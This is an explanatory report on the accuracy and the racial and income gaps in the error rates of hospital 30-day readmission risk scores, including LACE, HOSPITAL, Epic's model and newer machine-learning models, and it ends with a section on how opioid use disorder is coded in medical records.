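The reviewers applied the questions to LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and a model from the Johns Hopkins ACG system, a widely used commercial product for risk adjustment. Medical Algorithms' *Index of Franckowiak et al for All Cause 30 Day Readmission HATRIX* lists the ten items in HATRIX, which include earlier admissions, length of stay, heart failure, kidney disease and two kinds of medication. Patients with three or more earlier admissions have about five times the odds of readmission. For each model, one researcher rated each of the six sources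 of bias as a concern, unclear or of limited concern, and at least two others checked the ratings.

LACE and HOSPITAL had the most areas of concern, ACG had the most unclear ratings, and HATRIX had the fewest concerns. The reviewers warn against reading this as a ranking of the models, since each rating marks a point for a hospital to investigate. The ratings also depend on how much each developer has published, so a commercial product rated "unclear" may have a bigger problem than a score that is rated a "concern" but that anyone can inspect. Six of the seven reviewers worked at Johns Hopkins, where the ACG system comes from.

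The reviewers were concerned that LACE, with four inputs, and HOSPITAL, with seven, may leave out factors that explain differences between groups. They cited a study in which racial differences in readmission after a heart attack disappeared once researchers adjusted for a full set of patient factors. The developers of the ACG model used insurance claims, which include a prescription only if the patient fills it, but many hospitals run the model on health records, which include every prescription a doctor writes. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions than white patients, so the switch could affect the two groups' scores differently. Models that use test results may give higher scores to patients with better access to testing. Staff also do not always follow the scores. For one readmission algorithm, the score matched enrollment in the prevention program for only 65% of patients.

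The most important finding came from the validation stage. No study had compared any of the four models' performance between Black and white patients or between richer and poorer ones, although all four had been tested in other hospitals or countries and LACE and HOSPITAL had been in use for years. The closest research the reviewers found covered 50 prediction tasks on the text of medical notes, where predictions were more accurate for the majority group. The reviewers suspected that readmission models would underestimate risk for people who have trouble getting care, but they could not measure this from published papers.

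### How the 2024 audit worked

Two years later, Wang, Weiner and colleagues made the missing comparison for LACE, HOSPITAL and the Medicare model. They used state discharge databases, not electronic health records, with 1.9 million adult discharges from Maryland and 8.7 million from Florida between 2016 and 2019. The databases cover more than 97% of eligible discharges in each state, regardless of who pays, but have no laboratory results, medications or clinical notes. The outcome was an unplanned 30-day readmission, as defined by the CMS algorithm, to any hospital in the same state.

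The gap in readmission rates between Black and white patients was wider in Florida (17.1% against 13.9%) than in Maryland (12.8% against 11.1%). Patients were classed as low-income if they lived in the poorest quarter of their state's zip codes by median household income. Their readmission rate was 12.7% in Maryland, compared with 10.6% for everyone else, and 16.0% in Florida, compared with 13.6%. Zip code is a rough guide to a patient's own income, so these figures probably understate the difference between rich and poor patients.

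The researchers set the models' thresholds in different ways. For LACE they used the usual 10 points. The databases have no hemoglobin or sodium results, so the researchers dropped those two items from HOSPITAL and lowered its high-risk threshold from 7 points to 5. The lower threshold flags everyone the full score would flag, plus some patients with normal blood tests whom the full score would put at intermediate risk. In the 2011 validation data, 71% of patients with a potentially avoidable readmission had low hemoglobin, compared with 56% of the others, so hemoglobin helps predict these readmissions. Nobody knows whether including it would widen or narrow the gap between racial groups.

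The Medicare model has no customary threshold, so the researchers chose the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, known as the Youden index. This method gives a one-point drop in the false negative rate the same weight as a one-point drop in the false positive rate. Because about eight Maryland patients stay out of hospital for each one who returns, the chosen threshold produces many false alarms. LACE flagged 14.5% of Maryland discharges and HOSPITAL flagged 12.0%. The Medicare model flagged about half of the discharges it scored when using its original coefficients, and more than a third after retraining.

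### Error rates by race and income

| Model and state | False negative rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | AUC, white | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
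| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Medicare, original, Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Medicare, original, Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Medicare, retrained, Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Medicare, retrained, Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In Maryland, LACE missed 72% of the white patients who were readmitted and 63% of the Black patients who were. Among patients who were not readmitted, it wrongly flagged 11% of white patients and 16% of Black patients. For every model in both states, white patients had the higher false negative rate and Black patients the higher false positive rate.

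The income gaps were in the same direction but mostly smaller. In Maryland, LACE missed 65% of readmitted patients from poor zip codes and 71% of those from other zip codes. Among patients who were not readmitted, it wrongly flagged 15% and 11%, respectively. Across all the models and both states, the false negative rate was 3 to 7 percentage points lower in the low-income group, and the false positive rate was 2 to 6 points higher. The AUCs of the two income groups never differed by more than 0.02. The audit did not compare patients by sex or age.

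A footnote in the paper gives a P value of .41 for the racial gap in LACE's false negative rate in Maryland, which is almost certainly an error. The rates come from about 115,000 readmissions of white patients and 80,000 of Black patients, and chance would almost never produce a nine-point gap in samples that large.

Wang, Weiner and colleagues subtracted one group's error rate from the other's. If an audit of the same table used parity ratios, with the common limits of 0.80 and 1.25, the result would depend on whether it compared false negative rates or sensitivities. For LACE in Maryland, the ratio of the false negative rates is 63/72, or 0.88, which passes, but the ratio of the sensitivities is 37/28, or 1.32, which fails. For the retrained Medicare model in Florida, the false negative rates fail at 0.68 and the sensitivities pass at 1.22. When a model misses most readmissions in both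 groups, the ratio of its false negative rates will be close to 1 almost regardless of who gets flagged.

The threshold also affects which model appears least biased. The researchers concluded that HOSPITAL and the retrained Medicare model had the lowest racial and income bias in Maryland. But HOSPITAL flags the fewest patients, and a model that flagged nobody would have a 100% false negative rate and a 0% false positive rate in every group, so it would show no gap between groups. HOSPITAL's small gaps therefore cannot be credited to the score itself unless the models are compared with equal shares of patients flagged. *Assessing racial bias in healthcare predictive models* (2024), by the same team, examines how moving the thresholds changes the gaps.

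### Retraining the Medicare model

The researchers ran the Medicare model only on general medicine patients, who accounted for about 715,000 discharges in Maryland and 2.6 million in Florida. They applied LACE and HOSPITAL to all patients, so the models were not tested on the same group. They first used the published coefficients, then re-estimated them on a random half of the discharges in each state and tested the re-estimated models on the other half.

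Retraining raised the overall AUC from 0.66 to 0.74 in Maryland and from 0.65 to 0.69 in Florida. The gap between Black and white patients' false negative rates fell from 10 percentage points to 5 in Maryland and from 19 to 13 in Florida. In Florida, the gap narrowed only because the model missed fewer white patients; the rate for Black patients stayed at 28%. In Maryland, the retrained model missed 26% of the Black patients who were readmitted, up from 24%, but wrongly flagged 35% of those who were not, down from 54%.

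It makes sense that a model fitted to older Medicare patients would improve when refitted to adults of all ages in the state where it will be used. The audit does not show how much of the narrower gap came from the new coefficients, because the researchers also chose a new threshold for the retrained model.

### What the audit can say about calibration

Neither of the underlying statistics supports the abstract's claim that calibration was better for white patients than for Black patients, and for higher-income patients than for low-income ones.

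The first is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. To two decimal places, all 40 Brier scores in the paper, for four versions of the models in two states and five patient groups, equal the share of patients the model misclassified. This would happen if someone put the yes-or-no flag into the formula in place of the probability, because each wrong flag would count as 1 and each correct one as 0. The scores therefore measure how often the flag was wrong, not calibration. HOSPITAL had "the best calibration" in the paper because it flagged the fewest patients.

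The Brier scores also suggest the same problem. Predicting the average risk of 11.3% for every Maryland patient would give a Brier score of 0.10. The four versions of the models scored between 0.17 and 0.44 in Maryland, which would make them all worse than that constant prediction. Donzé and colleagues, who used real probabilities, got 0.08 for HOSPITAL in 2016.

The second statistic is the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts patients by predicted risk and compares the expected number of readmissions in each band with the actual number. A small P value is evidence that the two differ. Van Walraven and colleagues took a P value of .59 to mean that LACE fitted well, and Donzé and colleagues treated values of .05 or more as good fit on a similar test. The 2024 audit found P values below .001 for every model and every group and described this as excellent fit, when such values are evidence of poor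 calibration. That evidence is weak, because with millions of discharges the test will detect differences too small to matter to a hospital.

The audit also compared "predicted" readmission rates with observed ones. For LACE, the "predicted" rate was the share of patients who scored 10 points or more. In Maryland, this was 12.9% for white patients, against an observed readmission rate of 11.1%, and 18.6% for Black patients, against an observed 12.8%. The researchers concluded that LACE overestimated readmissions in every group, and most of all for Black patients and patients with low incomes. But a hospital that flags a patient at 10 points is not predicting that the patient will return. In Ontario, the expected readmission risk at that score was 12.2%.

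In two studies elsewhere, the share of patients LACE flagged as high risk was more than twice the share readmitted. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a study of 127,550 patients in Singapore, found that 16% scored 10 or more on LACE and were flagged, while about 7% had an unplanned readmission. The readmission rate was 18.4% among flagged patients and 4.9% among the rest. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (2025), an Australian study that found LACE only modestly accurate, cites a Canadian study of 26,000 medical patients in which LACE flagged 34% and 12.6% were readmitted. Moving the threshold by a point would change the share flagged, and so the "predicted" rate, without changing any patient's estimated risk.

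### A rough check from the published rates

A better test is whether flagged Black patients were readmitted less often than flagged white patients, as they would be if LACE overstated Black patients' risk. Combining the audit's readmission rates, shares flagged and false negative rates gives these approximate figures for Maryland.

| Per 1,000 discharges, LACE in Maryland | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
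| Flagged | 129 | 186 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 31 (24% of flagged) | 47 (25% of flagged) |
| Not flagged | 871 | 814 |
| Not flagged but readmitted | 80 (9.2% of unflagged) | 80 (9.9% of unflagged) |

In Maryland, Black patients were readmitted slightly more often than white patients, both among those LACE flagged and among those it did not. The difference was larger in Florida, where 32% of flagged Black patients and 27% of flagged white patients were readmitted. Among unflagged patients, the rates were 13% for Black patients and 12% for white patients. If Black patients had been readmitted at the same rates as white patients with the same flag status, their overall readmission rate would have been about 12.0% in Maryland instead of 12.8%, and about 15.0% in Florida instead of 17.1%. LACE flagged far more Black patients than white patients, but the flags did not account for all the extra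 readmissions among Black patients.

These figures suggest that LACE scores for Black patients are about right or a little too low, compared with those for white patients. The check is coarse because it uses only two score bands. Black patients in the flagged band may have had higher scores than white patients in that band, in which case some of the remaining difference in readmission rates is not an error. A proper test would plot the readmission rate at each of the 20 possible scores, separately for each group. The researchers had enough discharges to do this but did not report it, and they say they did not evaluate calibration or predictive parity as measures of bias.

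The AUC of LACE in Maryland was 0.68 in both groups, so the score ranks patients equally well in each. A larger share of Black patients score 10 or more, so the same threshold flags more of the Black patients who return and also more of those who do not. This difference explains both their lower false negative rate and their higher false positive rate. The invented groups A and B showed the same pattern. In all 16 of the audit's comparisons (four model versions, two states, race and income), the group with the higher base rate had the lower false negative rate and the higher false positive rate.

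### Differences between hospitals

The gaps varied a lot between hospitals within each state. In Maryland, most hospitals showed the familiar pattern for LACE and the original Medicare model, with more false positives among Black patients and more false negatives among white patients. The HOSPITAL score's gaps tended to be closer to zero than the other models' in both states. Florida's hospitals varied more than Maryland's, and more of them had large gaps.

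The gaps shrank as the share of Black patients in a hospital rose. In Maryland, the effect was clearest in hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals above that level, the gaps for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed. The gaps for the two versions of the Medicare model widened again in Florida hospitals where more than 60% of patients were Black, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such hospitals.

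The researchers note that the Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black were in neighborhoods with few resources, and that white and Black patients there had similar readmission rates, both above average. If two groups have similar risks, a score that tracks risk will make similar errors in each. The small gaps at these hospitals therefore fit the arithmetic explanation well and do not imply better care. They also show that a hospital cannot assume the statewide gap applies to its own patients.

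### Whether patterns of care explain the gaps

LACE had higher false negative rates for white and higher-income patients, but Wang, Weiner and colleagues did not conclude that it disadvantaged them, since these patients were less sick and were readmitted less often. In their view, white and richer patients tend to overuse care and sometimes return to the hospital when their risk is low, and a risk score will miss these readmissions. They think Black and poorer patients put off or skip care, so some who are sick enough to be readmitted have no recorded readmission and count as false positives.

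The researchers cite earlier studies of overuse and underuse, and in their own data Black patients were sicker on some measures. In Maryland, Black patients were on average seven years younger than white patients, yet they had longer stays (5.2 days against 4.7) and more chronic illness on the Charlson index. But length of stay and the Charlson index are two of LACE's four items, so these differences explain why more Black patients score 10 or more. They do not show that flagged patients who were not readmitted needed to be.

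The published rates also count against the explanation in its simple form. Unflagged white patients were readmitted slightly less often than unflagged Black patients in both states, but they would have been readmitted more often if white patients often returned when their risk was low. Flagged Black patients were readmitted slightly more often than flagged white patients, and their rate should have been lower if they often stayed away when they needed a hospital. The same reasoning applies to the concern in the 2022 review that routine emergency visits inflate Black patients' scores, though the state databases cover inpatient stays and may not count those visits fully.

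Underuse of care is still possible. Black patients may be sicker than their scores suggest and also go without some of the care they need, and the two effects could offset each other in the readmission rate. Many Maryland patients also get care in neighboring states, and readmissions there are not recorded. If Black patients are readmitted there more often than white patients, LACE underestimates their risk by more than the rough check shows.

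The practical advice from Wang, Weiner and colleagues applies whichever explanation is right. If a hospital saw the higher false positive rate among Black and low-income patients as wasted effort, it might cut back their follow-up and so take services away from the groups with more illness and more readmissions. They also advise against adding race to the models to close the gaps, unless race is a biological or clinical risk factor for the outcome. They treat the error rates as a routine screen for problems a hospital should investigate.

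Testing whether flagged patients needed care they did not get would require a measure of need that does not rely on hospital use. Researchers could, for example, phone patients after discharge, as the Ontario team did from 2002 to 2006, and ask about their symptoms as well as their readmissions. By December 2026 the journal listed 12 later works that cite Wang, Weiner and colleagues, and none has a title that suggests such a test or a repeat of the audit in other states.

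## Epic's readmission model and machine-learning models trained on hospital records

A nurse can calculate a LACE score from four facts, while Epic's records software includes a readmission model that automatically uses 27 facts from the chart and recalculates the risk throughout the stay. Researchers have tested the Epic model's accuracy at a handful of hospitals, but they have published almost nothing on how its errors differ by race, sex, language or insurance. Newer models that use far more of the record rank patients by risk more accurately, but there is also little evidence on how their errors differ between these groups.

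### What goes into Epic's score and who sets the threshold

Epic's Unplanned Readmission Model (version 1) is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Epic treats the model as proprietary, so the team that runs it at Duke could not publish the list of inputs, and Epic asked them to blur the variables in a screenshot. A year later, Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues published all 27 inputs in *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index and SQLape* (2021), their test of the model at Lucerne Cantonal Hospital in Switzerland.

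| Kind of input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Patient and current stay | Age; days in hospital so far |
| Other care | Emergency visits in the past 6 months; admissions in the past 12 months; any stay of 10 days or more in the past 12 months; any future outpatient appointment |
| Medication | Number of active orders; anticoagulants; anti-inflammatory painkillers; corticosteroids; antipsychotics; ulcer drugs |
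| Diagnoses | Cancer; deficiency anemia; electrolyte disorder; kidney failure; drug abuse; a modified Charlson index |
| Blood tests | Abnormal hemoglobin, calcium, urea nitrogen, creatinine or clotting time; whether anyone tested phosphate |
| Orders | Imaging; electrocardiogram; restraints |

The model's inputs do not include race, sex, language or insurance. Some inputs, such as an order for restraints or a phosphate test, depend on what staff did as well as on how ill the patient was. The model treats a blood test that nobody ordered as normal and a diagnosis that nobody recorded as absent. A patient who gets most care outside the hospital's own system will therefore tend to get a lower risk score than an equally ill patient whose whole history is in the chart.

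Epic built the model on more than 275,000 admissions to 26 American hospitals, according to Hwang and colleagues, though the Duke team reports only four hospitals. About 17% of the patients in Epic's data had an unplanned return within 30 days. The label excluded returns to other hospitals.

The software updates its 0-to-100 score every four hours, and each hospital chooses its own thresholds. Epic recommends basing them on multiples of the hospital's readmission rate, with high risk starting at three times that rate. At Lucerne, where 5.1% of patients returned, high risk began at 15.3%. Duke instead based its threshold on staff workload. Case managers and clinicians estimated that they could do extra work for a quarter of discharges, so the team chose 21, the cutoff for the top quarter of scores in early 2018. Under Epic's rule, Duke's main hospital, with a 12% readmission rate, would have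 set the threshold at about 36 and flagged far fewer people.

### Tests at Duke and Lucerne

Duke staff have published three of the tests. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support*, followed adult discharges from Duke's three hospitals for two years. Gallagher, Zhao and Goldstein (2022), in *A Readmission Risk Model for Hospitalized Patients Receiving Dialysis*, compared dialysis patients with other patients. Drew, Brenneman and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance*, studied patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics after discharge, at home or in a nursing facility. At Lucerne, Hwang and colleagues used Epic's coefficients to calculate scores for 2018 patients, then collected live scores after the hospital started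 using Epic in late 2019. All four teams used electronic health records and counted only readmissions to their own hospital or health system.

| Patients | Data from | Discharges | Readmission rate | AUC | Calibration | Results by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, all adults | 2018–2019 | 112,409 | 10–12% | 0.72–0.76 | Slope 0.97–1.07 | By hospital and service only |
| Duke, dialysis | 2017–2021 | 6,714 | 25% | 0.68 | Not in the letter | Age, sex, race and ethnicity, in one sentence |
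| Duke, intravenous antibiotics | 2019–2020 | 467 | 20% | 0.51 | Poor | None |
| Lucerne, rebuilt score | 2018 | 23,116 | 5.1% | 0.69 | Average prediction 8.3% | None |
| Lucerne, live score | Late 2019 | 7,071 | 4.3% | 0.53–0.68, depending on the day | Average prediction 7.3% | None |

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risk rises as steeply as the observed rate from the lowest-risk patients to the highest-risk. The slope can be 1 even when every prediction is too high. Duke's published averages imply a mean score of about 17 at the main hospital, where 12% of patients returned. The gap is partly because the team used each patient's highest score of the stay, and part of it may reflect returns to other hospitals. Drew and colleagues describe the score as a scale that doesn't correspond to specific probabilities, so a score of 21 does not necessarily mean a 21% risk.

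At Lucerne, Epic's model overestimated risk, which made its recommended risk groups inaccurate. Patients in the "low risk" group were supposed to have one to two times the hospital's average risk, but 3.8% of them returned, below the average of 5.1%. The model still ranked patients by risk roughly correctly, but no better than simpler tools did. Its AUC was 0.692, against 0.703 for LACE+, an 11-item extension of LACE, and 0.705 for SQLape, the Swiss quality measure, with overlapping margins of error. Men returned more often than women (6.0% against 4.3%), and sex is an input to LACE+ but not to Epic's model. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether Epic's other inputs make up for omitting sex.

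Error rates at Duke's threshold of 21 varied by service. At the main hospital overall, the threshold missed 47% of patients who were readmitted and flagged 23% of those who were not. Among surgical patients, it missed 70% of those who were readmitted and flagged 13% of those who were not. Among cancer patients, it missed 36% and flagged half. The version of the model Duke used allowed only one set of thresholds for all services and hospitals.

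The dialysis patients were readmitted more than twice as often as other patients (25% against 11%), and the AUC was slightly lower for them (0.681 against 0.705). At the letter's high-risk threshold, which seems to have been somewhat above 21, the model missed 29% of the readmitted dialysis patients and 68% of the other readmitted patients. Among patients who were not readmitted, it flagged 48% of those on dialysis and 12% of the others. The positive predictive values, 33% for dialysis patients and 27% for the others, would pass an audit that accepts ratios up to 1.25, but both error rates would fail by a wide margin. Gallagher, Zhao and Goldstein consider the score more useful for dialysis patients because it catches a larger share of their readmissions and a larger share of its flags are correct.

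This also affects the comparison by race, because 69% of Duke's dialysis discharges were of Black patients, compared with 31% of its other discharges. Suppose that, both among patients on dialysis and among those not on it, the model had the same error rates for Black and white patients and the two races returned equally often. Black patients overall would still have a false positive rate of about 15%, against about 12% for white patients, and a false negative rate of about 61%, against 67%. In Maryland, LACE also had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black patients than for white patients.

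The Duke letter says in one sentence that performance was comparable across sex, race and ethnicity and slightly worse among older people, with the figures in a supplement. If "performance" means the AUC, this suggests that the model ranked patients about equally well within each racial group. It would not show that error rates were similar, since dialysis patients and other patients also had similar AUCs despite different error rates.

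For patients on intravenous antibiotics, the score predicted readmission no better than chance. Patients' highest scores averaged 18.5 among those who returned and 18.2 among those who did not. Earlier hospital stays usually help predict readmission, but here both groups averaged 0.9 stays in the previous year. Many patients returned because of the infection itself or reactions to the drugs. Black patients returned more often than white patients (29 of 112, or 26%, against 60 of 329, or 18%), a difference that such a score could not have predicted.

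### The Northwell review

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York pooled the external validations of Epic's models published between January 2018 and August 2025. Epic had 41% of the inpatient records market in 2025, so a flaw in one of its models could affect many patients.

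Five studies of the readmission model, covering 145,595 patients, gave a pooled AUC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.73), slightly below the 0.73 that Epic had reported from a single site. More than three-quarters of the pooled patients were Duke's. The AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 across sites, and this variation matters more than the small shortfall to a hospital deciding whether to trust the score. One of the studies, at Denver Health, a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured people, found an AUC of 0.71 among 8,314 patients. This suggests that the model ranks poorer patients about as well as it ranks Duke's. Another study found an AUC of 0.69 among 1,289 cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania.

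The reviewers did not break results down by race, sex, language or insurance. They could not pool calibration, because most of the studies did not report it. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that some current ones can be adjusted to local patients. The spokesperson's example of an independently tested newer model was for sepsis, not readmission.

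Hospitals that run the model could fill the gap themselves, since they already have the scores, readmissions and patient demographics needed to audit its false negative rates. At Duke, the errors may matter less now, because Sperber and colleagues found that many staff no longer look at the score.

### An audit of 16 groups in Boston

Researchers without access to a hospital's own system often use MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) built readmission models from 415,231 adult admissions between 2008 and 2019, 18% of which were followed by a readmission within 30 days. The models had 26 inputs, including race, insurance, earlier admissions and medication counts, but no laboratory results. Adisa trained them on the earliest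 70% of admissions and tested them on the latest 15%.

XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, had the best AUC, at 0.696. LightGBM, a similar method, reached 0.689, and plain logistic regression reached 0.675. Adisa describes this as matching or beating LACE, but the LACE figures (0.60 to 0.68) come from studies of different patients.

The claim of good calibration is weak. LightGBM had the best Brier score, 0.146, but predicting 18% for every patient would have scored 0.148. XGBoost and logistic regression scored 0.217 and 0.224, both worse than that constant guess.

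Adisa ran the group comparison on LightGBM, not on the slightly more accurate XGBoost, with a threshold of about 23%.

| Group | Admissions | AUC | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 0.689 | 38.6% | 28.5% |
| Black | 11,299 | 0.694 | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 0.684 | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 0.683 | 37.2% | 29.3% |
| Other or unknown race | 4,119 | 0.690 | 40.5% | 28.9% |
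| Age 18–50 | 16,056 | 0.685 | 38.9% | 28.5% |
| Age 51–65 | 17,540 | 0.690 | 38.7% | 28.7% |
| Age 66–75 | 12,687 | 0.693 | 39.1% | 28.0% |
| Age 76–85 | 9,934 | 0.686 | 39.1% | 28.3% |
| Over 85 | 6,068 | 0.697 | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Men | 28,592 | 0.690 | 39.1% | 28.0% |
| Women | 33,693 | 0.689 | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Medicare | 31,738 | 0.695 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| Medicaid | 11,213 | 0.678 | 40.5% | 27.8% |
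| Private insurance | 17,552 | 0.685 | 38.7% | 28.2% |
| Other insurance | 1,737 | 0.708 | 37.3% | 30.1% |

Every group passed, but Adisa's limits were generous, allowing gaps of 0.05 in AUC and 10 percentage points in the false negative rate. LACE in Maryland would also have passed, with the same AUC for Black and white patients but false negative rates nine points apart. The results for smaller groups are also uncertain. The 1,966 Asian admissions include about 350 readmissions, so the true false negative rate for Asian patients could be five points higher or lower than measured.

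The table shows oddly similar false negative rates across groups, meaning the share of readmitted patients who were missed. The rates for 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds differ by less than a percentage point. The differences across all 16 groups are about as large as they would be if patients had been sorted at random. In Maryland and Florida, by contrast, the false negative rates of white and Black patients differed by 5 to 19 points, depending on the model.

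Equal error rates can be real if the groups at one hospital have a similar spread of risk. Readers could check this with readmission rates by group, but Adisa does not report them. Matching the scores to the wrong demographic details would produce the same table, though nothing in the paper suggests this happened. The code is public, so anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could find out whether it did.

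### Whether more data and larger models predict better

Gallagher and colleagues counted 14 published readmission models for medical or mixed patients, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.84 and an average of 0.73. Epic's model is typical of these. A newer model from Mayo Clinic has an AUC of nearly 0.80, mostly because it uses more of the record.

Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, used Epic records of 617,841 discharges from Mayo Clinic's 19 hospitals between July 2017 and March 2024. The model's inputs were selected from 277 candidates. A basic version had an AUC of 0.717, which rose to 0.790 when the researchers added data on the course of the stay, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. The final 30-day AUC was 0.796. The model was well calibrated on average, with a mean predicted risk of 16.5%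 and an observed rate of 16.3%.

The team then trained the same kind of model on MIMIC-IV and reached 0.781, well above Adisa's 0.696 from the same hospital. The extra inputs probably explain much of the difference, but the two studies may also have defined readmission differently. Adisa aimed to predict unplanned returns, while Alkayali and colleagues counted a patient's first return and do not mention excluding planned ones. A scheduled return for chemotherapy is easier to predict than a return after a fall at home.

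The gain is useful to a hospital with limited staff. If Mayo flagged the 20% of discharges with the highest predicted risk, it would catch about 53% of returns. Duke's main hospital had to flag about 27% of its patients to catch the same share. But most of this accuracy is in predicting returns during the first week. Among patients still at home after seven days, only 16% of those in the top 5% of predicted risk returned in the second week.

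Epic is also moving to larger models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) introduced a family of models that work somewhat like language models but learn from sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results instead of words. To estimate a patient's risk, the software generates many possible continuations of the record and counts how often a readmission appears in them, so it doesn't need separate training for readmission. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe the current version, which has 4.3 billion parameters and learned from Epic's pooled records of more than 300 million patients. The team tested it on 30-day readmission and other tasks. It generally matched or beat its predecessor, a model about a quarter of its size, on the tasks both could do. The team lists performance across patient subgroups among the things that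 still need testing.

Prediction models can also use clinical notes. In an early study, *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (2019), Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi used the topics in psychiatric notes to predict psychiatric readmission within 30 days. The model's accuracy differed by type of insurance, which they treated as a rough guide to income. The errors of a similar model for deaths in intensive care also differed by sex. Research on 50 note-based prediction tasks, cited by Wang, Landers and colleagues in 2022, also found differences between patient groups.

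### Whether better accuracy narrows the gaps

A perfect model would make no errors and so would have no gaps between groups. Raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.80 is a much smaller improvement. A rough estimate of its effect assumes two groups with readmission rates of 10% and 17.5%, like the invented groups A and B. It also assumes that the model is calibrated and equally accurate in both groups, that its scores follow bell curves, and that the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 20%.

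| AUC in both groups | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 76.5% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 27.7% |
| 0.80 | 53.4% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.90 | 32.3% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 15.9% |

Raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap in false negative rates from 32 percentage points to 21. Group A's rate falls by more points because the model was missing more of its patients. But the ratio of the two groups' rates only falls from 1.7 to 1.6, so the model would still fail an audit based on parity ratios. It would fail even at an AUC of 0.90, which no readmission model described here approaches.

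The evidence is limited but fits this pattern. Retraining the Medicare model in Maryland raised its AUC and halved the gap between Black and white patients' false negative rates, although the threshold also changed.

The calculation assumes that both groups benefit equally from a better model, which may not be true when the improvement comes from extra data. A 277-input model has little to work with when a patient has few recorded visits. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions Using Limited Structured Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), which compared models on New York data from 2019, included only visits with a valid identifier linking them to the patient's other visits. The paper acknowledges that a model in actual use would have to handle incomplete records. If poorer patients' histories are more often scattered or unlinked, this kind of test leaves out the people for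 whom the model is likely to do worst.

Some developers have tried to reduce the gaps. In *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*, Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues (2024) used notes and other records from 38,581 operations at Novant Health in North Carolina between 2015 and 2021, and adjusted their model for bias by gender and insurer. In *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, Lu and Xu (2026) generated artificial patient records to balance the racial groups in data on people with diabetes.

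At Mayo, readmission rates differ far more by employment than by race, which suggests that an audit of a more accurate model should look at employment. Black patients returned after 17.3% of discharges and white patients after 16.4%, so a calibrated model would probably have small racial gaps at any level of accuracy. The rate was 24.5% for patients recorded as disabled and 11.7% for those in work. With a single threshold, the model would probably miss a much larger share of the returning patients who have jobs than of those recorded as disabled, and wrongly flag a much larger share of the disabled patients who do not return.

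## How opioid use disorder is identified from records

Hospitals can count readmissions from a list of stays, but opioid use disorder appears in a patient's record only if a clinician recognized it and wrote it down. Most prediction models use the diagnosis codes that clinicians enter for billing as their label. Researchers who compared those codes with full charts found many coded patients who probably do not have the disorder, and evidence that a much larger number have it but no code. If clinicians diagnose some groups more readily than others, error rates measured against the codes can be equal across groups even when the true error rates differ.

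### The diagnosis and its codes

Clinicians diagnose opioid use disorder when a patient meets at least two of 11 criteria within 12 months. The criteria come from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's current manual, and include craving, taking more than intended, use in physically dangerous situations, and failing at work, school or home because of opioids. Two other criteria, tolerance (needing more of the drug for the same effect) and withdrawal (illness after stopping the drug), do not count for patients who take opioids only as prescribed, because most people who take them daily for months develop both.

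Billing codes use older terms for opioid use disorder. In ICD-10, the version of the International Classification of Diseases that American hospitals use to record diagnoses, F11.1 means opioid abuse and F11.2 means opioid dependence. Both terms come from the previous edition of the psychiatric manual, in which "dependence" meant roughly what clinicians now call severe opioid use disorder. Many doctors also use "dependence" to mean the body's adaptation to a drug. A doctor who enters F11.2 for a patient with back pain who has taken oxycodone as prescribed for five years may mean only that stopping suddenly would make the patient ill, but a model developer will count that patient as a case of the disorder.

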